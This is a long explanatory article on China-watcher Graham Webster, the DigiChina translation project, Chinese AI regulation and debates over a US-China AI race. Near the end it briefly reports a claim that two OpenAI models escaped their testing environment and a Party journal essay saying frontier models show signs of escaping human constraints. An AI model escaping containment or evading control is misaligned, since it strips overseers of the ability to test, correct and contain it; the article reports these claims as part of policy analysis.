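# Graham Webster on China's AI policy and US-China competition

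## Graham Webster's career and the DigiChina Project

Graham Webster is an American researcher who studies China's technology policy and its role in US-China relations. He is a research scholar at Stanford University and editor-in-chief of the DigiChina Project, which translates Chinese laws, plans and speeches on digital technology into English and explains them. He believes outsiders should read the original laws, regulations, plans and speeches rather than rely on reports about them. He also objects to describing US-China competition as a single "AI race", and asks governments that restrict technology to state the purpose of each restriction.

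People listen to Webster's views mainly because he reads the Chinese documents, spent five years running unofficial talks between the United States and China, and edits DigiChina, which has translated many of those documents into English. His degrees are in journalism and East Asian studies, and he neither builds AI systems nor makes policy.

### From Beijing to Stanford

Webster started as a reporter. He wrote for outlets including The Boston Globe, Talking Points Memo and the San Jose Mercury News, according to the EastWest Institute, a policy organisation where he later worked in communications. Some time before 2012 he also wrote a blog from Beijing on technology and society for CNET News, according to *Graham Webster*, a witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the commission in 2000 to study and report on US-China relations.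 He was an editor at the Center for American Progress, a left-of-centre think tank in Washington, and taught East Asian politics at New York University.

From 2012 to 2017 he worked at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, where he ran its "Track II" dialogues, according to his Stanford biography, CISAC's *Graham Webster*. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials from two countries discuss problems that their governments find hard to discuss directly. He also ran "Track 1.5" dialogues, which include serving officials. This work gives him a kind of evidence that few commentators on Chinese technology have. In 2018 he told Congress's commission that he knew first-hand from such meetings how much Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance had sharpened Chinese fears about foreign equipment. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the talks are private, but it fits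 what Chinese officials were publishing at the time.

DigiChina began as an informal group of people at several think tanks, consultancies and universities. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster recalls that they wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to colleagues who could not read them, and that they "roped" him in while he was still at Yale. From 2017 the group was based at New America, a Washington think tank, with Webster as cofounder and coordinating editor. On 6 June 2019 New America (2019) announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with a new Stanford programme on geopolitics and technology. The handover took more than two years, although the project is usually said to have moved to Stanford in 2019. New work was published at Stanford from March 2021, and the older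 work moved there that October, according to New America (2021).

### How DigiChina works

DigiChina rests on Webster's view that although China's political system is often opaque, a great deal about its technology policy is public for anyone who reads Chinese. He made the point in an interview with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, in response to people in Washington who often say the policy is secret. The interview is undated, but in it he refers to a coming "second Trump Administration or a Biden Administration", which places it before the November 2020 election. By then DigiChina had published more than 80 translations and analyses, with contributions from more than 40 professors, think-tank scholars, students, and analysts from government and industry. The Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, a founding partner, supplied staff and student researchers.

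Many contributors worked on DigiChina during time paid for by their own employers. The project's central budget came from an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, and later from a two-year Ford Foundation grant. Relying on outside contributors gives a small project a wide range of expertise. It probably also means that what DigiChina translates depends partly on who is free and interested that month, so its archive covers only a selection of Chinese policy.

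The translation of China's 2017 national AI plan is the best-known example of the method. The State Council, China's cabinet, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) put the whole text into English twelve days later. Four people signed it: Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Webster, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, an analyst who worked on China's military technology. Nobody outside the group can say which wording is Webster's.

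The most widely quoted line in the State Council's AI plan was its aim of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan also set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. Readers who knew only the 2030 slogan would have missed the State Council's admission that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms and trailed developed countries in high-end chips.

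The English translation is hard to read. Creemers and his colleagues translated official formulas such as "five in one" and "four comprehensives" literally, and they added subjects in square brackets where the Chinese sentences had none. They also asked readers to send corrections. In October 2018, Webster changed "Next Generation" to "New Generation" in the title to match the project's other work. He noted the change at the top and linked to the unedited original.

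The same day, the translators published a guide to this literal text, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). In part one, Creemers explained how Chinese planners work: the leadership names the era's main problem, smaller problems follow from it, and the country must solve them all before moving to the next stage. He judged the AI plan closer to a wish list than a moonshot and thought some phrases were there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy, but he warned that the plan had real money and political capital behind it. In part two, Triolo and Webster asked whose interests the plan served. They pointed to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had tied AI to nearly every programme it ran. Kania wrote the third part, on innovation and military use.

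Kania thought China might lead the world in AI and could surpass the United States, but Triolo and Webster doubted that one nation could lead in AI "generally", because so many applications depend on data from a particular language or place. A Chinese company with unmatched software for Chinese speakers, for example, could not necessarily sell the same service in other languages. That example has held up poorly, because large language models learn many languages at once, and people all over the world now use Chinese ones in English. Their forecast about private companies was more accurate. They expected these companies to put China among the leaders in several applications by 2030, with or without a government plan, and companies did build the country's leading models.

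DigiChina kept following the plan after that first week. In January 2018 it published a translation of the industry ministry's three-year action plan (*Translation*, 2018), which contained more immediate guidance and some concrete measures for judging progress to 2020. A month later, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) published a longer essay, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, on which parts of the programme would be hardest. The project also compiled a lexicon of recurring slogans. One entry covers *wangluo qiangguo*, the official phrase for China's digital ambitions, which can be translated as "cyber superpower" or the milder "cyber great power".

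DigiChina's output shifted over time toward longer work, as its newsletter archive shows from 2023 on. In April 2023 the project was still producing quick translations, including one of China's draft rules on generative AI. That August it gathered specialists to comment on a scholars' draft of an AI law. It followed with a report in March 2024 on how Washington and Beijing were each restricting access to data, and an essay that October on China's rules for sending data abroad. In May 2025 eight specialists analysed a message on AI from Xi Jinping, China's leader, to the Politburo. The newsletter also became less frequent, going out six times between late January and August 2023 but only twice in all of 2024. Because the newsletter is only one of the project's channels, this count is a rough guide to how much DigiChina produced.

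### Writing and press work

Webster's chapter "What Is at Stake in the US–China Technological Relationship?" appeared in 2022 in *The China Questions II*, a collection from Harvard University Press. He has written for Foreign Affairs, Foreign Policy and MIT Technology Review, among others. "China's Tech Turnaround", an essay listed on The Wire China's *Graham Webster* page, treats Beijing's crackdown on technology companies and its later heavy investment in AI as parts of a long pattern of shifts in how the government handles the sector. He also writes a newsletter called "Here It Comes", according to Tech Policy Press' *Graham Webster* page. An earlier one was called Transpacifica.

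According to CISAC, reporters at The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Bloomberg also quote him. These quotations are weaker evidence of his views than his own essays, because a reporter picks one or two sentences from a conversation and usually leaves out the question that prompted them.

### The 2018 testimony

Webster's fullest early statement of his views is his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 8 June 2018, his first appearance there. The commission's *Hearing on U.S. Tools to Address Chinese Market Distortions* (2018) includes his spoken remarks, a longer prepared statement and his answers to questions. He sat on a panel about Chinese "techno-nationalism", the drive to replace foreign technology with domestic products, alongside the economist Lee Branstetter, the intellectual-property lawyer Mark Cohen and Willy Shih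 of Harvard Business School.

Webster argued that the United States could not stop this drive. Trying to halt it completely, he wrote, would be "akin to fighting gravity". Chinese leaders saw dependence on foreign technology as a threat to national security and to the Communist Party's survival, and they wanted the economy to produce more valuable goods as wages rose. But outsiders could influence the form the drive took, because Chinese officials respond to what other countries do. As an encouraging example, he cited Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, which had shaped China's own privacy rules. His discouraging example was the US Commerce Department's recent decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American components after it broke a settlement. That decision strengthened the Chinese view that the country needed its own parts.

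Shih agreed with Webster about ZTE. He told the commission that everybody had asked him about the case when he was in China four weeks earlier. He even said that American chokeholds of this kind were why China had *Made in China 2025*, its plan for high-tech manufacturing, but Beijing issued that plan in 2015, three years before the ZTE order. The episode supports Webster's more modest claim that the cutoff reinforced a belief Chinese officials already held.

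Most of the prepared statement deals with regulation. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, placed special duties on operators of "critical information infrastructure", a term regulators had left so loose that it might cover almost anything. "Where there is ambiguity, there is discretion", Webster told the commissioners. Officials could use the ambiguity to help or hurt any company they chose, and companies could use it to lobby. It was also unclear whether companies' existing arrangements with the authorities would hold under the new law. As an example, he cited a dispute over a version of Windows 10 that Microsoft and a Chinese state company had developed for government users. Ni Guangnan, a prominent engineer, demanded that purchases stop until a new review had taken place, with access to the full source code. A few days later, an engineer at a testing centre that was likely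 to take part in such reviews defended Microsoft's approach. Webster had translated Ni's comments himself and the other engineer's with colleagues. The dispute shows that well-placed people disagreed in public, but not which of them had more influence over the outcome.

His recommendations followed from the same reasoning. He wanted Washington to:

- bring complaints at the World Trade Organization where Chinese rules broke trade commitments, and stop offering "dubious" national security grounds for its own tariffs
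- coordinate with allies and industry instead of antagonising them
- give any measure it justified by national security a clear and credible connection to national security
- put more money into basic research and keep the country attractive to foreign talent
- use regulation to push American companies towards technology that protects privacy and free expression
- keep indictments and sanctions cases from becoming bargaining chips in trade talks.

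Webster still supported some tighter controls. He told the commissioners that CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, needed broader coverage, and Congress expanded its powers that August. He also pressed for the committee to be more open because, in his experience, Chinese negotiators pointed to its secrecy whenever Americans complained about China's.

Webster's recommendation that the government should "police practices, not peoples" drew the sharpest challenge. Larry Wortzel, a commissioner, took it as criticism of American counterintelligence and asked what should happen when court cases show that a particular state uses students as spies. Webster answered that individual Chinese people were not to blame for what their government did. If a laboratory's work was so sensitive that Chinese researchers needed special authorisation, he said, then researchers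 from France, Germany or Wisconsin should need it too, since Beijing could always recruit someone with a different passport. This is a persuasive case for protecting the most sensitive work, but it does not fully answer Wortzel's point about frequency, because an agency with few investigators still has to decide where to look first. Branstetter, who borrowed Webster's phrase in the same session, conceded to another commissioner that any well-constructed process would end up naming China as a country of concern.

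Webster was less sure about data. Michael Wessel, the commissioner who had pressed Branstetter, called data the most valuable commodity in AI and asked what Congress was overlooking. Webster doubted that China's larger population gave it a decisive advantage, because in some applications extra data helps less and less once a dataset reaches a certain size. When Wessel asked where to draw the line between open and closed data, Webster said he had no good answer.

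### Chips, models and the terms of the later debate

Since 2018 the American debate about Chinese technology has shifted towards AI and the chips behind it, and it has acquired its own vocabulary. *Compute* is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. The largest models need many thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers a model acquires during training. Many Chinese developers release their models this way, and they cannot withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and there is no agreed test for it.

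*Export controls* are rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The requirement also covered some chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips within the limits for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover those as well. Unlike the ZTE order, which punished one company for breaking a settlement, the 2022 rules applied to a whole country, whatever the individual buyer had done.

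## Reading Chinese AI policy in the original documents

Webster argues for reading original documents both because they are public and because he thinks familiar labels lead people to conclusions before they have looked. In his interview with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center before the 2020 election, he listed "AI arms race", "cyber authoritarianism" and "decoupling" as caricatures. He allowed that they gave people a framework for debate, but said they tended to make people prejudge how a huge number of developments would turn out. Someone who already sees China as a case of "cyber authoritarianism" will expect a Chinese privacy law to be a sham, and may never notice the clauses that restrict what companies do with customers' data.

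He also reads policy over long periods, as he did in "China's Tech Turnaround" (The Wire China, July 2024). Seen that way, Beijing's decision to block the stock-market listing of Jack Ma's finance company, Ant Group, looks less unusual, and so does the later spending on AI. Taken alone, the decision looks like a government turning on its own industry, and the spending looks like a reversal.

### The Chinese term for AGI

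The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), translates back into English as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, Webster explains that the term distinguishes specialised systems, such as one that only recognises faces, from systems that may be useful for things nobody anticipated. He says it does not include the idea of a threshold, the arrival of what he calls "the Everything Machine or the God Machine".

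A statement from April 2023 shows how the mistake happens. In it, the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A translator follows the dictionary and writes "AGI". An American reader takes AGI to mean superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and concludes that China's leaders have decided to race for it. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and the Politburo could have been reacting to a program that wrote essays, translated and produced code.

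The government's later actions fit the plainer reading better. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's 2025 message to the Politburo, independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that Beijing responded to ChatGPT by reforming markets and widening access to compute and data, rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI champions. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that the official account of that 2025 session did not mention AGI, superintelligence, or even large language models. Kyle Chan's newsletter High Capacity published a similar view in February 2026, that the Chinese term for AGI appears in only a few official texts and seems to mean something closer to general-purpose AI in them.

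But the term sometimes means more than that. Webster said that the head of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American investors in January 2025, wants to build the Everything Machine. More people in the industry now talk this way. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

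Webster wants outsiders to be "much more modest and ask follow-up questions about what people mean", and he does not offer a better translation himself. Outsiders can ask those questions at a conference in Shanghai, but when they read a Politburo readout they have to infer the meaning from budgets, later rules and who gave the expert lecture.

The English terminology is now unsettled too. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already responded politely to the new term, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported. Chinese translators of American documents now have to work out what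 the phrase means, as Webster does with Chinese terms.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening address. The Trump administration had published its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. Webster, who was at the conference, thought the timing was probably a coincidence. But he wondered whether Chinese diplomats had picked the name "action plan" to match the American one, since they have several other words for a proposal.

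Most of the contents were familiar to Webster. Chinese diplomats had issued global initiatives on cybersecurity and data security in earlier years, with the same stress on state sovereignty and mutual respect. Solidarity with developing countries and the central place of the United Nations were also old themes. Webster told Hendrix that China favors the UN partly on the principle that every country belongs to it, and partly out of self-interest, because a permanent seat on the Security Council lets China veto anything that happens at the UN. He overstated the second reason, since the veto applies only in the Security Council. The UN's main resolutions on AI have gone through the General Assembly, where China has one vote like every other member.

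Webster found the plan's phrase "multi-stakeholder governance model" new. Such a model would give companies, researchers and other non-government groups a role, whereas on internet governance China had traditionally preferred "multilateral" arrangements, meaning governments only. The plan also went further than its predecessors in suggesting specific mechanisms, such as a global platform for sharing data. It favoured open-source AI but repeated the standard Chinese demand that technology be "controllable", and Webster could not see how a government would manage both.

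The text did not bind Beijing to do anything, and no other government or organisation had signed on. Webster called much of it "vibes-based", but he thought it might show what China would attempt over the next few years. In one respect it did, because by July 2026 China had a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on that month's conference, called the organization a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. She noted that China's earlier attempts at such bodies had not been very successful, and wanted to see a broader range of countries join before she believed in this one.

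### China's rules on AI

Webster calls the foundation of Chinese AI regulation "the three laws". He told Hendrix that the first dated from 2017 and that he thought the other two took effect in 2021, which is right. They place duties on anyone who runs a network or handles data. AI companies do both, so the laws apply to them even though none is an AI law. Regulators then added narrower rules for particular uses.

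| Rule | In force | Main provisions for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 1 June 2017 | Security duties for network operators |
| Data Security Law | 1 September 2021 | Grades data by importance and restricts the handling of important data |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 1 November 2021 | Limits the use of personal data, including in automated decisions |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Users can switch off personalised recommendations |
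| Rules on "deep synthesis" | 10 January 2023 | Visible labels on synthetic media that could mislead the public |
| Interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Duties covering training data and output for services open to the public |
| Measures on labelling AI content | 1 September 2025 | A visible label, plus a hidden one in the file's metadata |

Webster's summaries are sound but looser than the texts. He told Hendrix that charging a customer more on the basis of personal data is "just simply illegal in China". Article 24 of the personal information law bans *unreasonable* differences in price when an automated system sets them, so an official or a judge has to decide what is reasonable. He had warned Congress's commission about this kind of discretion in 2018. He also described AI labels as "just the rules now" in August 2025. The deep synthesis rules already required visible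 labels in some cases, but the broader labelling measures came into force four weeks after the interview.

Which version someone reads also matters. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* collected reactions during the public comment period. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version calls for companies to take effective measures to make it more accurate, and exempts research that never reaches the public. Someone who read only the April translation would think that China required all generated content to be accurate.

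Webster says these rules have a double purpose. Some serve public safety and ordinary civil law, he says, and others exist to stop people discussing 1989 or calling Xi an idiot. The generative AI measures support his view. Article 4 forbids output that incites people to subvert state power, and it also tells companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age or health. The hidden label on an AI-generated video must identify the service that made it, which is useful to both fraud investigators and censors.

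In June 2026 Webster compared the two countries in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a written exchange among specialists. He argued that each government was regulating AI much as it had regulated the internet. China had produced dozens of binding and non-binding documents on generative AI, while the United States relied mostly on existing law, lawsuits and voluntary commitments. The safety agreement that the White House reached with leading AI companies in September 2026 fits this description, since it was also voluntary.

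He added that other countries could learn from China even if they did not share its goals, because its experience "may show which levers work and which don't". The claim is modest and good, but readers cannot tell from the texts alone whether a lever works. They also need to know what happened after officials used it.

### What the texts leave out

Enforcement is the biggest gap. When DigiChina's *Forum* gathered comments on a draft AI law in August 2023, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart pointed out that the personal information law already had provisions on automated decisions that harm individuals, but that to his knowledge nobody had enforced them. Those provisions include the pricing rule that Webster cited two years later as settled law. Another contributor, Mingli Shi, described how several agencies still shared responsibility for policing privacy, a situation known in Chinese as "nine dragons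 governing water", even though the law had assigned one of them to coordinate the work.

Webster said that the rules are enforced, in waves. He described the regulator's yearly "Clean and Bright" campaigns, one of which in 2025 targeted influencers and platforms that failed to label AI content. He also said companies are used to working under the rules. His account is fair as a general picture, but it doesn't cover how often anyone is penalized or for what.

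Some of the gaps are deliberate. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, told Kuo, in *Agile Governance*, that the technology changes before regulators can write a thorough rule, so they have to move fast and accept that they "can't be comprehensive". A Chinese AI rule is often a first attempt, so its wording is a weaker guide to future policy than that of a European statute.

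Important decisions also appear where a reader of AI policy would not look. Another contributor to the ChinaFile exchange described a Hangzhou court ruling about a man who checked the quality of a language model's work. His employer said AI could now do much of his job, offered him a lower-paid one and dismissed him when he refused. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. Court judgments are primary sources too, so the case is consistent with Webster's method, but it shows that the method requires reading widely.

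Diplomatic documents have a different weakness in that they are meant to win people over, so DigiChina's writers compare the promises in them with China's known interests. After the 2026 conference, Johanna Costigan, the project's editor-at-large, considered how Xi's statement that AI should not erode other nations' cultural uniqueness would apply to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data and traditional characters. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting such a model.

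Foreigners easily mistake drafts by Chinese scholars for government policy. China's State Council announced in May 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. That August a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published its own draft, which proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of activities that would need a permit. Introducing the translation for DigiChina, Webster told readers that such drafts sometimes feed directly into legislation but sometimes lead to nothing. In the early 2000s a government office asked scholars to draft a personal information law. They produced a draft in 2005, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text survives in the 2021 law. That law bears some resemblance to a later draft, from 2019, led by Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University, who took part in the whole legislative process.

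The AI draft has so far taken the slower route. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that it had reached version 2.0 by April 2024, with experts from 20 academies and universities behind it. At least two other groups of scholars have written rival drafts. Yet Caixin's (财新网) *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still had no single national AI law in November 2026, so Webster's caution in 2023 was well placed.

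### Existential risk in Chinese documents

One of Webster's own readings, from August 2025, has held up less well. He told Hendrix that Chinese regulation was hands-off about future dangers and that nothing in it was "seriously contemplating existential risk" from a language model that becomes a superintelligence. He was describing the rules, and called himself agnostic about the risk.

This was accurate as a description of binding rules, but there were already signs of concern elsewhere. In the spring of 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI posed "unprecedented" risks, without naming a particular danger, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, wrote in DigiChina's forum on the session that Chinese standards bodies and security experts were increasingly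 referring to advanced risks, including existential ones.

In July 2026 Xi went further by speaking publicly of "loss of control" (*shikong*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. She doubted it proved much about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue its makers' intended goals, because Chinese officials use "control" for everything from cybersecurity to a preference for domestic technology.

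The plainest statement came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) more loosely, as a burst of progress. The term AGI is ambiguous in a similar way, but the ambiguity matters less here because the words about human survival are clear.

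The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay about diplomacy. Most of the rest is about the gap between rich and poor countries, slow and fragmented international rules, and unnamed states that impose export controls. The writer, Qing Yuan, wants AI to stay under human control and wants governments to draw red lines, but does not call for slower development. Qing suggests that countries start by cooperating on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and recommends "true multilateralism" through the UN and the new Shanghai organisation. The essay does not include the "multi-stakeholder" wording that Webster noticed in 2025.

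On 27 November the journal's website, 求是网, ran a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). It dropped the section on remedies but kept the survival warning word for word, so the editors evidently did not consider the warning a mistake.

How much weight a document carries depends on who issued it. A law from the National People's Congress binds everyone, and a regulator's measures bind the companies they cover. A speech by Xi has no legal force, but officials throughout the system are expected to act on it. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, so its essays show what the leadership is willing to have said in its name. But this essay's byline gives only a name, with no title or institution, and the essay ranks well below an article by Xi in the same journal. It strongly suggests that the idea has become respectable in the Party, but it is weak evidence that any decision has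 been made.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, told reporters that China would speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026), a National Business Daily report, gives the remarks at length. Wang spoke for a powerful agency about actual legislation, but gave no date for a draft. The commission had made much the same promise on 31 July, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The harms Wang listed were lost jobs, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence on chatbots, but not loss of control.

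Webster's remark therefore still describes China's binding rules, but it no longer describes Party language. An official draft of the AI law would be the best evidence of whether the rules will change too. The scholars' draft of 2023 had articles requiring human control over AI that operates autonomously. If the government's draft kept them, that would be stronger evidence than another essay.

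## Objections to a single US-China AI race

Webster included "AI arms race" in his list of caricatures before the 2020 election. He made his fullest case against the idea in 2026, in a spring essay and a June comment for ChinaFile. In the comment, he wrote that he had "recently argued" the point, probably referring to the essay. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 73* (2026) summarised the essay on 28 May, along with pieces by several other writers who doubted the race story.

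Webster accepts that the United States and China compete, but he complains that people who talk about a race seldom say what the winner would gain. In August 2025 he told Hendrix that he keeps pushing people to "specify what it is they're concerned about and justify it".

### The argument

"AI" can mean facial recognition, drug discovery, code generation or chatbots, and Webster points out that American and Chinese organisations are strong in different areas. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) supports this. It describes Chinese robotaxi companies expanding in cities around the world and Chinese robotics firms racing to build humanoid robots by the thousand, helped by the country's ability to make hardware cheaply. According to the summary of a June podcast with Chan, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the United States leads in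 software and in agentic models, which carry out long tasks on their own.

Some claims that the US and China are on different AI paths are convenient for the side that is behind. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls the Chinese argument that language models are not the best route to AI "self-serving". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), thinks China may not be as far ahead in using AI as many people assume. He counts three races, for the most capable models, for adoption at home and for adoption abroad. This is more useful than dropping the word "race", because people can then ask who is ahead in each one.

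Webster's point about separate technologies is also somewhat weaker now. One large language model can write code, translate and help a chemist, so a lead in general models carries over into more fields than it did in 2017, when he and Triolo doubted that any nation could lead in AI "generally".

He also asks whether "a marginal lead on some metric makes any practical difference". Often it makes very little difference. In the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin cites data from the coding tool Cursor showing that its most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025. A programmer who switched to each new model a month late would have been at little disadvantage.

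In cybersecurity, however, a short lead matters a great deal if it lets one side find holes in the other's software months before the other does. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of the threat it posed to computer security. Another contributor to the ChinaFile exchange wrote that Chinese officials had sought access without success, and that Chinese security contractors admitted they had no comparable tools.

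A company's lead may also do little for its country. The best test came in 2026, when, according to The Spectator, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, for anyone who was not a "US person". So Washington can make a company's lead national in the sense of shutting other people out, but that alone doesn't put the models to any national use. The order excluded allies as well as Chinese users, and it conflicted with the administration's own plan to get most of the world using American AI. Officials have to choose between restricting access and spreading American AI, and the goal of winning the race doesn't help them decide.

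Webster wrote in his spring essay that AGI, which many people would name as the race's finish line, has always been a "speculative and diffuse" idea. He wrote that AGI already exists by some definitions and is so remote by others that he could see no path to it. The Chinese term is even looser. Americans don't agree on the vocabulary either. When Mark Zuckerberg published his vision of "superintelligence" in July 2025, Webster thought it sounded like "Microsoft Word on steroids". He had expected something closer to the world-devouring machine in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject.

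Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, makes much the same objection. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, he writes that "the Space Race" made sense as a name because everyone knew the goal was to land people on the Moon. He sees no such goal in AI. Ball wants the United States to compete hard, so the objection is not limited to people who want less competition.

The last step is that a superintelligence, if one arrived, would stay under its developers' control, which Webster told Hendrix was a "kind of insane assumption". Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country. She imagines chess champions playing aggressively in a place where all the prizes are for checkers, so they really are playing chess but gain nothing by winning.

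There is already a little evidence about whether builders can control their AI. Sebastian Mallaby, introducing the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, said OpenAI had admitted that two of its models escaped from their testing environment. This is much less serious than an AI defying a government, but anyone who assumes that the builder will be in control still has to justify that assumption.

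### What he grants

Webster thinks the military competition is real. Both militaries are building forces to fight each other if they have to. He wrote in June 2026 that the most genuine racing between the two nations is in military uses that are still "largely unrealized", such as autonomous weapons and language models that help with cyber operations. He told Hendrix that he disagrees on this point with people who dismiss the whole subject, and with those who do not want to see US-China relations as geopolitical competition at all.

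Webster calls it "totally reasonable" for someone in the Pentagon who worries about a war with China to want a decisive advance in AI to happen in the United States. But he doubts whether this "magical moment" is coming, and calls it a big bet.

This narrows Webster's disagreement with the race view a good deal. If both sides agree that a sudden breakthrough would matter enormously, they differ mainly over how likely it is. But even a planner who thinks it unlikely has reason to prepare, just as governments prepare for wars they do not expect. A one-in-ten chance of falling permanently behind a rival would justify a lot of spending. Webster acknowledges that policymakers have to make bets, but he does not say how small the chance would have to be before they could ignore it.

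### The Chinese Einstein

In April 2025 a congressman asked witnesses at a House hearing how to explain the race to the American people. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that within five to ten years every American would carry the equivalent of an Einstein on their phone. Then he asked, "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?" Hendrix put the question to Webster that August.

Webster doubted that intelligence is a matter of computation and that a phone would have the power to run an intelligent system. But he accepted for the sake of argument that "highly capable text extrusion machines" were on the way, and asked what would follow if Chinese companies made them.

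Webster accepted that censorship would matter. China regulates what chatbots may say, so apps such as DeepSeek's avoid politically sensitive parts of Chinese history. The weights of the model underneath may or may not carry the same censorship, he said, and the American company Perplexity had tried to remove it from DeepSeek's model and offer the result to its own users. He argued that someone who wants help with mathematics or programming loses nothing if the tool gives evasive answers about the Communist Party, and he hoped that in ten years nobody would be relying on a chatbot for the truth about history anyway. For everyday work, he said, "it doesn't matter if it's Chinese", and he found something xenophobic in the question of whether it does.

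His reply deals well with censorship but leaves out other reasons to care who makes the tool. Code can contain security flaws that its user never notices. An app sends what people type to a company that answers to its own government. A supplier can also cut off its customers, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found out in 2026. Downloading an open-weight model avoids the data and cutoff problems, but not the security flaws. None of these worries is specific to China, so a German or an Indian could ask Schmidt's question about an American Einstein.

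### "Democratic AI"

Some people want the United States to win because they expect American AI to be democratic. Webster told Hendrix that this idea was "completely nuts". He also wrote in his newsletter, which he quoted in an undated post, that nobody can assume American systems are "in any meaningful sense democratic".

Webster found an example in the administration's plan, which calls for AI that is objective and free of ideological bias. The wording reminded him of the Chinese regulations he had spent years translating, which forbid content in vague terms. He overstated the case when he said that the plan makes any mention of diversity programmes illegal. It recommended removing such references from a federal risk-management guide and asked agencies to buy only from developers whose systems met the standard for objectivity and freedom from bias. This puts pressure on companies that sell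 to the government, but they can still build what they like for other customers.

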